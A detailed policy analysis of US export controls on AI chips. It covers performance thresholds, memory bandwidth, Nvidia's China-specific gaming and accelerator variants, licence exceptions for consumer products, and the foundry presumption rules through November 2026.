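The original test of October 2022 covered chips that both had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100, its leading accelerator of 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 GB per second, so the test was evidently designed to cover it. The newer H100 exceeded both limits.

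Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had links of 400 GB per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the processors in these chips as basically identical to those in the A100 and H100, apart from the slower links and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. AI developers could manage with these limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work to cope with the slower links.

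This test had almost no effect on gamers. The RTX 4090, which launched in the same month, has a TPP of about 5,285, but it was not restricted because it communicates through an ordinary PC slot at 64 GB per second, which is too slow to meet the link condition.

In October 2023 the bureau replaced the link condition with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. TPP alone could now put a chip in the top class, which brought the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, under the rule. The link condition had been easy for Nvidia to avoid, but it had kept gaming cards out of the rule.

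The density limits address another way around the rule, in which a buyer could get several small chips that together match the speed of one large, restricted chip. Each small chip has a low TPP score, but if it is as advanced as the large one, it does as much work per square millimetre. Mondaq also describes a "gray zone" of less powerful chips whose exporters must notify the government in advance.

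A complex rule can also affect products it does not target. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that many firms unfamiliar with export law would either not know whether they were complying or withhold legitimate products to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rejected the complaint that only a handful of specialists could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations in 3A090.

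Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 limits, which in practice keep a single-die chip below a TPP of 2,400. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 avoids the limits only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the largest die a lithography machine can print. Just below 2,400, the density has to be under 3.2, so the die must be larger than about 740 square millimetres, as the H100's already was. Nvidia could keep the fast memory and restore the full 900 GB per second links because the revised test did not measure memory or link speed.

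In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security set a second, higher pair of limits. It now reviews applications to export a chip from the United States to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. It reviews other applications with a presumption of denial.

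These limits also follow particular products. The H200 scores 15,840 with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the bureau names, scores about 20,900 with 6,000 GB per second. Google's TPU7x and Nvidia's Rubin exceed both limits. Gaming cards are far below them, but the test doesn't exempt those cards from 3A090, because it governs how officials review a licence application, not whether the exporter needs one.

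A maker can't repeat the H20 strategy of cutting processing speed while using ever-faster memory, because the chip has to stay below the limits on both. The memory bandwidth limit covers ordinary graphics memory as well as HBM, so changing the type of memory doesn't help. Memory that the chip reaches over a link may be a gap, because it can count towards interconnect bandwidth instead, which the rule doesn't limit. But exporters have to declare the interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of any memory in the same package, and an independent US laboratory then checks samples from each shipment. Officials could refuse a licence for a chip that exploited the gap.

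Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing exports of the H200 cut the gap between the fastest unrestricted and exportable chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, the same gap as under the 2022 rule, before the bureau restricted the H800.

### Other measures applied to the same chips

The table lists the five chips above, plus the laptop GPU and the L40S, Nvidia's data-centre card with graphics memory. The figures for Apple's chips are estimates.

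| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | HBM | Link speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 3,350 | yes | 900 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 4,000 | yes | 900 |
| L40S | 5,860 | 9.6 | 864 | no | 64 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 1,792 | no | 128 |
| RTX 5090 for laptops | 2,850–3,650 | 7.5–9.7 | about 900 | no | no dedicated link |
| Apple M4 Max | about 900 | not published | 546 | no | no dedicated link |
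| Apple A17 Pro | about 350 | about 3.4 | 51 | no | no dedicated link |

No threshold based on speed alone separates the data center chips from the consumer chips in this group. A limit low enough to include the H20 also includes both gaming products, while a limit just above the RTX 5090 exempts the L40S and the H20 along with all the consumer chips. A maker can always get below a speed limit by disabling circuits, but the buyer then needs more chips for the same training run.

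Density works less well on its own. Any limit that included the H20 would also include a phone chip, because density mainly reflects how new the manufacturing process is and how much of the die the designer devotes to matrix arithmetic. It does not measure the chip's total computing power, so the regulation applies density only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. A designer can also lower a chip's density by making the die larger or adding another one. A second die made on a 16-nanometre process would be relatively cheap, and its area would count toward the chip's total.

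Memory bandwidth separates AI chips from consumer cards much better. A limit of 2,500 GB per second would cover the H100 and H20 but no consumer product in the table. It would miss the L40S and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with the same bandwidth as the RTX 5090. If the rule counted only separate memory chips, as the January 2026 definition does, it would also miss Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, which relies on memory within the die. To avoid the limit, a designer would have to slow down the memory, which would make the chip produce text more slowly for each user. An H20 cut to 2,500 GB per second would lose more than a third of its single-user speed.

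A rule based on the presence of HBM would sort these seven chips the same way. It is easier to check, because HBM is a physical component. A chipmaker that avoided HBM would have to switch to graphics memory, and even the RTX 5090, with 512 data wires, has less than half the H20's bandwidth. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security already defines it for its separate controls on memory, which cover stacks that carry more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre, whether or not they follow the industry standard. Those controls don't apply to HBM packaged with a chip whose main function is processing, so they did not restrict the H20.

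An HBM rule could also affect future gaming cards. AMD sold several with HBM between 2015 and 2019, including the Radeon VII. A bandwidth limit would not have covered these cards, since the Radeon VII's memory supplies about 1,000 GB per second.

A link-speed limit of, say, 200 GB per second gives the same result, and it would have covered the H800. But a limit that low is closer to the speed of ordinary PC slots, which doubles with each generation. The next version carries 256 GB per second, so a gaming card that used it would exceed the limit without being any better suited to a data centre. Slow links also hinder running models less than training them, particularly if the model fits on one chip.

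Memory bandwidth is probably the best of these measures, and the government could combine it with speed. A rule that controlled only chips with both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a bandwidth of at least 2,500 GB per second would cover the H20 but not the RTX 5090. But it would exempt other cards that use graphics memory, including some that Nvidia sells for data centres. The 2022 test also required chips to meet two conditions, and Nvidia could make chips that failed one of them without losing much of their value for AI. Failing the bandwidth condition would reduce that value more.

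### Why fixed thresholds catch more consumer products

The A100 of 2020 has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of 6.0, just above the limits of 4,800 and 5.92. The limits are thus close to the performance of a six-year-old accelerator, and consumer cards have been catching up with it. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2020, the RTX 3090, has a TPP of about 2,280. The RTX 4090 exceeded the TPP limit two years later with 5,285, and the RTX 5090 has 6,704.

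Cheaper cards follow a few years behind. The RTX 5080 scores about 3,600. If its successor gains 27%, as the RTX 5090 did over the RTX 4090 in ordinary arithmetic, it will reach about 4,570, just below the limit. A gain as large as the RTX 4090's over the RTX 3090 would take it well past the limit.

Laptop chips without a separate graphics processor may be the next to cross a threshold. Apple added matrix circuits to the graphics cores of its M5 generation and says these cores have more than four times the M4's peak speed for AI. The same gain in a chip the size of the M4 Max would raise its TPP to roughly 1,450, close to the 1,600 at which density starts to matter. These chips have dense circuitry, so once they passed 1,600, only their consumer status would keep them out of 3A090.

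A limit on memory bandwidth would become outdated more slowly than a limit on TPP. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, bandwidth rose from 936 to 1,792 GB per second, a factor of 1.9, while TPP rose by a factor of 2.9. The bandwidth limit would still need revision eventually. If each of the RTX 5090's data wires carried 40 billion bits per second instead of 28 billion, the card would reach 2,560 GB per second.

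Raising the thresholds would release consumer products, but it would also let designers build faster accelerators. To release the RTX 5090 by changing the thresholds alone, the bureau would have to raise both the TPP limit and the density limit, perhaps to 7,000 and 10, and adjust 3A090.b to match. This would also release the A100 and L40S. More importantly, Nvidia could design a successor to the H20 for the new limits. A chip with a TPP of 6,990 on the same 814-square-millimetre die would have a density of 8.6, within both limits, and three times the H20's arithmetic speed with the same memory and links.

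Whether raising the thresholds to spare consumer cards is acceptable depends on the government's aim. If it wants to keep a rival some distance behind, the thresholds can rise as the best chips improve. Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU of 2025 has a TPP of about 56,000, nearly 12 times the 4,800 limit, so the government could raise the limit and still preserve a large gap. If it wants to keep everyone below a fixed amount of AI computing, improvements in the best chips don't justify relaxing the rule, and the conflict with consumer hardware gets worse with each generation.

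Governments could also evade an AI treaty by designing chips that fall just below its thresholds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that checking a limit on large training runs would involve labelling certain chips as AI chips and excluding the rest, much as US export controls do. They assume that any evaders would be governments with ample resources. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 so that it could keep selling to China, but a government could pay for chips designed to evade a treaty even if no commercial buyer wanted them.

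## The exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres

The US rules consider a chip's purpose as well as its performance, because performance figures alone do not separate gaming cards from AI accelerators. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt from the AI controls if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. Faster consumer chips remain on the control list, but exporters can often ship them under a licence exception. The exception did not keep Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, on the market in China, where Nvidia withdrew it in 2023 and replaced it with a slower version.

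### How the rules apply to a gaming card

The two exceptions are called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). The US government created NAC in October 2023 and split ACA off from it the following April, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). The conditions for both appear in Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. Under that text, an exporter of the RTX 5090 would go through these steps:

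1. Decide whether Nvidia designed or marketed the card for data centres. Either would be enough to disqualify it. Nvidia sells the RTX 5090 to gamers, and its driver licence forbids data-centre use, so the answer is no.
2. Check the TPP. The RTX 5090 scores 6,704, so it stays on the control list. An RTX 5080, at about 3,600, would drop out here and need no licence under the AI chip rules.
3. Find the class. The chip belongs in 3A090.a, the most restricted one. A parallel entry, 4A090.a, covers cards and computers that contain such a chip, so a finished gaming PC with an RTX 5090 inside is controlled too.
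4. Check the destination and the buyer. The exporter needs a licence or an exception for countries in three US groupings: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes, including China). Some close partners are exempt even if they appear in these groups. A company with its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau counts as restricted wherever its office is.
5. Choose the exception. NAC is for shipments to D:5 countries, Macau and companies based there. ACA is for the other restricted countries.
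6. Notify the government if the shipment uses NAC. ACA requires no notification. Both normally require a written purchase order.

A NAC notification must reach the bureau at least 25 days before the first shipment, a period that pauses during a lapse in government funding. The exporter must state the card's TPP and performance density and include a data sheet or similar evidence of how the maker designed and marketed it. The bureau then either issues a confirmation number or tells the exporter to apply for a licence. One notification can cover repeat shipments of the same product to the same end user, up to the quantity and value declared.

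NAC is therefore closer to a quick licence review than to a true exemption, and IAPS describes it as available at the bureau's discretion. ACA is much looser, because the exporter judges for itself whether the product qualifies. ACA also covers resale within China, so a distributor there can resell a card imported under NAC without notifying the bureau, unless a separate rule restricts the buyer or the use.

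Neither exception is normally available when another part of the regulations requires a licence because of who the buyer is, how the buyer will use the product, or an embargo. For example, an exporter can't use NAC to send gaming cards to a Chinese company on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign organisations.

### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule removed several licence exceptions, but Holland & Knight do not list NAC or ACA among them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the rule also returned the general licence requirement to the three country groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

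Whether gaming cards bound for those five countries need a licence depends on which wording of ACA applies. The 2024 text covers only countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which do not include the five. A version from January 2025 covered almost the whole world. Under the 2024 wording, a shipment of RTX 5090s to a shop in Singapore needs a licence unless an American company owns the shop, whereas ACA covers the same shipment under the broader wording. Cards with a TPP below 4,800 are unaffected either way.

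The rule also weakened the protection that a gaming label gives to cards used in data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, its new control on remote computing covers everything in 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it includes the RTX 5090. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the cards will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing, equivalent to about 1,800 RTX 5090s. Exporters can't use NAC or ACA, because this is one of the end-use rules that override them. The control would not apply to a data centre filled with RTX 5080s, because they are not 3A090 chips.

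### The RTX 4090 and its Chinese replacements

Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 in October 2022 and sold it in China for about a year, at a list price of 12,999 yuan. On 17 October 2023 it told investors that the new US rule would require a licence for the card, as it would for accelerators such as the A100 and H100. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* described the rule as introducing an exemption for consumer chips. The RTX 4090 nominally qualified for licence exception NAC.

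Nvidia withdrew the card from China anyway. A 25-day notification suits a planned delivery to a known customer better than a card that distributors sell in large numbers to the public. If the Bureau of Industry and Security refused, Nvidia would have to apply for a licence, and the bureau had announced that it would presume denial for China. It was safer for Nvidia to sell a slower card that needed no permission.

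Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090D in January 2024 at the same list price as the RTX 4090. Nvidia disabled about 11% of the cores, which lowered the TPP from 5,285 to about 4,710. The performance density was still about 7.7, high enough for 3A090.a to cover the card if Nvidia had marketed it for data centres. The card's exemption therefore depended on both its lower TPP and its status as a gaming product.

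| Card | General-purpose cores | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | TPP | On the AI chip list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 16,384 | 24 | 1,008 | 5,285 | yes |
| RTX 4090D | 14,592 | 24 | 1,008 | about 4,710 | no |
| RTX 5090 | 21,760 | 32 | 1,792 | 6,704 | yes |
| RTX 5090D | 21,760 | 32 | 1,792 | 4,750 | no |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 21,760 | 24 | 1,344 | 4,750 | no |

Nvidia was more selective with the next generation. The RTX 5090D, released in January 2025, kept all the cores and memory of the RTX 5090, and Nvidia reduced only the speed of its AI arithmetic, by 29%. This left ordinary graphics performance almost intact. It may not have hindered AI developers much either, because the RTX 5090's half-speed mode for training was already under the limit of 4,800 and Nvidia did not have to slow it.

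In August 2025 Nvidia introduced a second version, the RTX 5090D V2, with a quarter less memory and bandwidth. It probably did so because of the licence requirement that had stopped sales of the H20 accelerator that April. The Financial Times reported that Intel, which received a similar requirement, told Chinese customers it applied to chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second or more. The original RTX 5090D was above that figure and the V2 is just below it.

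The direct effects fell mostly on Chinese gamers. For a few weeks they could not buy a new flagship card through official channels, and retailers raised prices for the remaining stock. They then paid the old price for a card that Nvidia said was about 5% slower in demanding games. The V2 had 24 GB of memory, down from 32 GB, though few games need more than 24 GB. The reduction mattered more to people who run AI models at home, because a model that fits in 32 GB may not fit in 24 GB. Gamers in the United States and Europe could still buy the full versions.

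Nvidia had to develop and stock separate products for one country. It reports gaming revenue as a whole, so outsiders can't tell how many sales it lost. Chinese AI companies lost little when the RTX 4090D arrived, since it had 89% of the RTX 4090's matrix speed and the same memory. The 2023 restriction thus harmed gamers only slightly, but it also barely reduced the gaming card's usefulness for AI. The V2's smaller memory limits AI work more.

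As of December 2026, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 still need NAC or a licence to enter China, while the V2's specifications keep it off the AI chip list. Licence review has been less strict since January 2026, when officials began considering applications case by case for chips below certain limits. Both cards are well below those limits. But the policy (Federal Register, 2026) also requires proof that the recipient has adequate security procedures. A data centre can supply this proof, but a shop selling cards to the public can hardly do so for its customers. The policy also covers only exports from the United States, and manufacturers assemble most gaming cards in Asia.

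### The dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule

The argument over consumer products intensified in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send 3A090.a chips to any country. Nvidia responded that the rule would control technology already common in gaming PCs and consumer hardware. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for almost all US chip revenue, said that the rule covered "both data center and consumer products", regardless of their use or the quantity bought.

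The industry was right that the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 belong in 3A090.a. Sending either card to Germany would therefore have required authorisation for the first time. The parallel entry for computers extended the requirement to gaming PCs containing either card.

But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also widened ACA, the exemption for such products, to cover every destination except Macau and the D:5 countries, and every buyer except companies based in those places. An exporter could have sent an RTX 5090 to Germany, Poland or India without applying for a licence or notifying anyone. The rule's caps on computing power for each country were part of the review of licence applications, and gaming cards exported under ACA needed no application. Consumer products with a TPP below 4,800 remained outside 3A090.

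The industry's complaint would have been much more serious without the wider ACA. The rule's separate exception for small orders covered up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 4,000 RTX 5090s, but it excluded sales through distributors, which is how most gaming cards reach shops.

Sellers would still have had to classify each product, establish where the buyer had its headquarters and keep a written purchase order. Read literally, the rule also applied to resale within a country, so a Polish wholesaler would have needed to meet ACA's conditions. These requirements would have added paperwork and legal risk, but they would not have come close to banning gaming PCs.

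The association had a stronger argument about unfinished chips. A companion rule on foundries presumed that most advanced dies were for data centres, whatever the customer planned to do with them. The association warned that dies crossing several borders during manufacture would use up each country's cap repeatedly, even if they ended up in consumer goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security had partly addressed this with a manufacturing exception, under which shipments did not count towards the caps. But the exception excluded companies based in China, and the association pointed out that it did not cover repairs or refurbishment.

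Nobody can compare these predictions with actual sales, because the administration announced in May 2025, before exporters had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

The same rule would have changed NAC, including for gaming cards. Officials would have considered whether a chip exceeded a TPP of 2,800 or a bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second, and whether the buyer would install it in a cluster or use it in a standalone machine. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 exceed both figures, so their intended use would have mattered more, and exporters would have had to supply information about any cluster the cards were meant for.

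### Whether to keep the label

A rule based on purpose is open to abuse because the maker supplies most of the evidence. A company could sell an AI chip under a gaming name and write the data sheet to match. The test also does not stop buyers from installing genuine gaming cards in data centres, because it depends on the maker's intentions and not on how the card is later used.

The TPP ceiling limits how much an exporter can gain from a false label, but it leaves a large gap. Suppose Nvidia gave a chip the H20's memory and links, raised its TPP to 4,790 and sold it as a workstation product. If officials accepted that description, the chip would fall outside 3A090, even though it would have twice the H20's arithmetic speed and run large models just as well. Officials could cite the word "designed" and object that nobody designs a desktop chip with links of 900 GB per second. However, the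 exporter judges first whether the exemption applies, and it does not have to notify anyone if the chip's TPP is below 4,800.

IAPS accepts that the distinction is imperfect but recommends keeping it for now. Its researchers argue that chip designers can work around almost any precise technical definition, and in 2024 they knew of no proposal that could withstand this. They want the government to replace the label once a good enough definition exists. Until then, they want the bureau to refuse exceptions for future gaming cards that are highly suitable for large AI workloads, and for buyers with close ties to listed companies. They would also require makers to investigate their distributors more thoroughly.

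A test of purpose is harder to satisfy by disabling a few circuits than a numerical limit is. Nvidia designed the A800, the H20 and the RTX 4090D to fit successive numerical limits, each within months of a rule change. A test of purpose can also distinguish products that would be in the wrong order if ranked by performance. The L40S server card is slower than the RTX 5090, but it cannot use licence exceptions NAC or ACA because Nvidia sells it for data centres.

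But the same example shows that the label is a poor guide to what the hardware can do. An AI company that cannot get the L40S may settle for RTX 5090s, which are less convenient, take up more rack space and come with less warranty cover. For exports to China, protection depends more on the bureau's power to refuse a NAC notification than on the label.

A sensible compromise would keep the exemption for consumer products but add a memory bandwidth ceiling of around 2,500 GB per second. Nvidia could then no longer avoid the controls on a chip with the H20's memory bandwidth by selling it as a workstation product. The ceiling has to be that high to protect gamers, because a limit of 1,400 GB per second, the apparent limit behind the RTX 5090 D V2, would also catch the RTX 5090.

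This compromise works better for an export control than for a worldwide halt. Nvidia has a strong reason to describe its products honestly to the US government, since it needs the bureau's cooperation for far more valuable sales. A state secretly building AI chips would have no such reason and could describe them however it liked, so inspectors would need to judge the hardware itself and where it was installed.

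### Workstation cards and desktop AI machines

The test is hardest to apply to professional hardware. The RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card from 2022, uses the same die as the L40S, and their TPPs are almost equal, at about 5,830 and 5,860. The workstation card has its own fan and can qualify for NAC or ACA, while the L40S cannot. Nvidia also sells the newer RTX PRO 6000 in a workstation edition and a fanless server edition.

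The exporter of a finished card can cite its cooling system and sales material as evidence that it wasn't designed or marketed for data centres, but a bare die has neither. The die that the RTX PRO 6000 shares with the RTX 5090 could end up in a gaming PC, an architect's workstation or a server.

Desktop AI machines raise a different problem, because the rules refer to data centres and not to AI. Nvidia's DGX Spark has a TPP of about 2,000, based on its advertised 4-bit speed. If the bureau accepts that a machine made for a desk is not a data-centre product, the Spark falls outside 3A090 even though it is built solely for AI. One machine provides little computing power, and although a company could buy hundreds, their slow memory would make them a poor substitute for accelerators.

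The larger DGX Station is a harder case. It also sits beside a desk, but Nvidia builds it around a data-centre GPU with HBM, and its TPP is many times the 4,800 limit. An exporter could argue that the machine qualifies for an exception, but only by ignoring the chip inside. To sell it to China, the exporter would have to make that argument to the bureau in a NAC notification. Under ACA, it could ship the machine on its own interpretation, but would risk a penalty if officials later disagreed. A bandwidth ceiling would settle the question without anyone having to decide what counts as a data centre.

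## Controls at the foundry and the phone and car chips they caught

A bare die (an unpackaged chip) lacks most of the evidence that exempts a finished gaming card. Since January 2025, US rules have required foundries to presume that any logic chip (one that processes data instead of storing it) made with a fairly modern manufacturing process is a restricted AI chip, unless a party the US government trusts vouches for it. Until the November 2026 rule, a packaging company could clear a Chinese phone chip by counting its transistors. That rule removed this option, which held up phone, television and car chips along with AI chips.

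### What a foundry can see

A customer's design files tell the foundry which shapes to print on each layer of the chip. Working out total processing performance (TPP) from these files is difficult because an engineer would have to find the multiplication circuits among billions of transistors, establish which number formats they handle, and know the clock speed at which the customer plans to run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this problem in the January 2025 rule and added that contracts may forbid the foundry from analysing the files at all. A design is a chip company's main trade secret, and the foundry also works for its competitors.

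Packaging makes the problem worse because a customer can order dies just small enough to avoid suspicion, then hire another company to join several of them in one package. The finished product may exceed the limits even though no single die does, and a foundry that shipped bare dies would never see it.

In 2024, TSMC told US authorities that a processor it had made was inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, according to Capacity's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of 7nm AI chips to China*. Huawei is on the Entity List, so its suppliers need licences. The Commerce Department then ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain 7-nanometre designs to Chinese customers. Macao News' *China's tech firms brace for more restrictions* reported that Chinese designers were already worried the halt would spread to central processors, driving chips and high-end phone chips.

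In October 2023 the bureau had given foundries a rule of thumb called Red Flag 19, a warning sign that applied to products with both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry that saw this combination had to ask about the buyer, the use and the destination. If doubts remained, it was supposed to ask the bureau for advice or apply for a licence.

Red Flag 19 barely affected consumer products. The RTX 5090 gaming card has 92 billion transistors but no HBM, and phone chips have fewer than 50 billion transistors and no HBM. However, the bureau found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the limits in 3A090. For example, the H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,840, so a chip of the same design with 49 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 9,700, twice the 4,800 limit. Red Flag 19 gave no guidance on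 an order for such a chip, and the foundry had little to rely on except the customer's word.

### The presumption and the ways out of it

The January 2025 rule relies on process node and transistor count, which are easier to check than performance. A foundry always knows which node it used, and it can work with the packaging company to establish the number of transistors in the finished product. The rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer meant it for data centres.

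The presumption covers a very wide range of chips. The 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are about ten years old, and chips made on them are common in phones, televisions and cars. But the presumption mainly affects foundries that send chips to a designer or a packaging company. It does not apply to products that the control list classes as computers, so a shop that exports finished laptops does not have to rebut it.

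Most orders escape the presumption because an approved company designed the chip. The bureau's original list of approved designers has 33 names, including Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Sony and Tesla. When one of these companies states a chip's TPP and performance density, the foundry may rely on the statement. Approval of the designer does not change how a chip is classified, so Nvidia's H200 is still in 3A090.a and needs a licence for China, while its gaming chips go through the ordinary tests for consumer products.

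A designer that is not on the list can count as "authorised" instead. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of US partner countries, A:1 and A:5, and must have neither a location nor an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. It must also agree to give the foundry information, including product names and quantities, which the foundry passes to the bureau every quarter. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire on whether the designer's business is genuine, whether the designer appears on a US restricted list, and whether there are suspicious signs, such as a party that seems to be overpaying or a freight company named as the final destination.

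The bureau put the reporting duty on foundries because there are far fewer of them than designers. It expected most business to continue without licences, since designers in Taiwan and the partner countries account for the vast majority of foundry revenue.

Everyone else can avoid the controls if the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the chip's transistor count is below a set limit. The foundry can do this if it packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, because it then knows what the finished product contains. The original list of approved packaging companies has 24 names, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC, and none has its headquarters in China.

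| Date of shipment | Limit with HBM (billion transistors) | Limit without HBM (billion transistors) |
|---|---|---|
| Until the end of 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
| 2029 onwards | 30 | 40 |

The bureau gave no figure for 2028 in its explanation, though it presumably meant the limit of 35 billion to continue. The higher limits allow for the growth of ordinary chips, and the HBM condition keeps accelerators from benefiting. In the first two years, however, HBM made no difference, so a chip with 29 billion transistors could pass with or without it. The omission is odd, given how well HBM separates accelerators from consumer chips.

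### Counting the transistors

Nobody literally counts transistors. The rule uses an estimate for each die:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre that the process node can produce, even if the designer packs them less tightly. For a product with several dies, the test uses the total for the finished package, so a customer cannot pass it by splitting one large chip in two and joining the pieces again.

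The table applies the formula to four consumer chips and the H100. The transistor densities used, about 200 million per square millimetre for TSMC's 3-nanometre processes and 140 million for its 5-nanometre family, are rough outside estimates. Apple's die areas are also estimates.

| Chip | Die area (mm²) | Density (million per mm²) | Count by the formula (billions) | Maker's own count (billions) |
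|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro (phone) | 104 | 200 | 21 | 19 |
| Apple M4 (laptop) | 165 | 200 | 33 | 28 |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 (gaming) | 378 | 140 | 53 | 46 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 750 | 140 | 105 | 92 |
| Nvidia H100 (accelerator) | 814 | 140 | 114 | 80 |

The phone chip is well below the limit of 30 billion transistors. A die of the same size would reach that limit only if density rose to almost 290 million transistors per square millimetre, so phone processors should stay under it for some time.

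The M4 is under the limit by Apple's own transistor count but slightly over it by the formula, because parts of a real chip are less tightly packed than the process allows. It would pass in 2027, when the limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion. Both gaming chips are far over every limit in the rule, including the one for 2029.

Apple and Nvidia avoid these problems because they are approved designers, so their chips don't have to pass the transistor test. For large consumer chips, the exemption has always depended on who designed them. Even before November 2026, a packaging company could not have cleared the RTX 5080 if an unlisted company in Malaysia had designed it.

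Transistor count is a poor guide to AI performance. Apple says the M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion. Yet even the M3 Max's successor, the M4 Max, has a TPP of only about 900. Apple uses its transistors for processor cores, graphics, video circuits and on-chip memory, while Nvidia devotes far more of the H100 to matrix arithmetic.

Some AI chips also fall within the limit of 30 billion transistors. At 140 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip with 30 billion would have an area of about 214 square millimetres. With the H100's performance density of 19.5, it would have a TPP of about 4,200, nearly twice that of the H20. The chip would still legally belong in 3A090.a, and a foundry that knew this could not ship it freely. But if the designer lied about the chip's performance, the foundry could not detect this from the transistor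 count.

### The routes that closed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule kept the presumption that foundries had been applying to 16- and 14-nanometre chips since January 2025. For designers in certain countries, however, an attestation from the foundry or an approved packaging company can no longer overcome it. Morales describes the treatment of these chips as an expansion of the controls to all chips, but the presumption predates the rule.

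According to National Law Review, the closure applies to designers that are located or have an ultimate parent headquartered in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia or one of the other three countries newly subject to licensing. Either condition is enough, so the closure covers both a Chinese-owned design company in Germany and a German-owned one in China.

Another provision requires a licence for any 3A090.a chip that a foundry or packaging company ships for a designer who is neither approved nor authorised. The licence is required wherever the chips are sent, so a Chinese designer can't avoid it by having them shipped to a warehouse in Europe.

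| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm, MediaTek) | Own statement of performance | No change |
| Unlisted, in Taiwan or a partner country | Authorised, with quarterly reports by the foundry | No change until 31 December 2026 |
| Chinese | Transistor count by the foundry or an approved packaging company | Individual licence |
| Unlisted, in one of the five added countries | Transistor count | Approved status or individual licence |

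Chinese designers are in the worst position because, unlike a start-up in Singapore, they cannot apply for approval. The January 2025 rule excludes any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau from the approved list. The bureau reasoned that such a company might be pressured to give foundries false information to obtain restricted chips.

TSMC can ship Apple's A17 Pro phone processor based on Apple's statement, while a chip like Xiaomi's XRING O1 now needs a licence. The XRING O1, a 3-nanometre phone processor from 2025 that TSMC makes, has 19 billion transistors on a die of 109 square millimetres, by Xiaomi's figures. The A17 Pro has the same number of transistors on a die of almost the same size. The formula gives about 22 billion transistors for the Xiaomi chip, well under the limit, and neither chip uses HBM.

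The rule's effect on a phone depends more on who designed its processor than on the phone's brand. Most phones from Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo use processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek, both approved designers, so the rule does not affect the supply of those chips. It does affect the chips that Chinese phone makers design themselves.

Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot be authorised, because Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5, and expect immediate disruption for firms without approved status. An Israeli firm can therefore clear a large chip only with approval or a licence. It is less clear whether this also applies to small chips. Israel belongs to group D:4, but the older licence requirement for AI chips exempts it as a close partner. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarises the closure as applying to designers in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips, which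 would seem to spare Israel. However, the preamble, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), refers to D:4 without mentioning an exemption. On that wording, an unlisted Israeli firm would need approval or a licence even for a chip the size of a phone processor.

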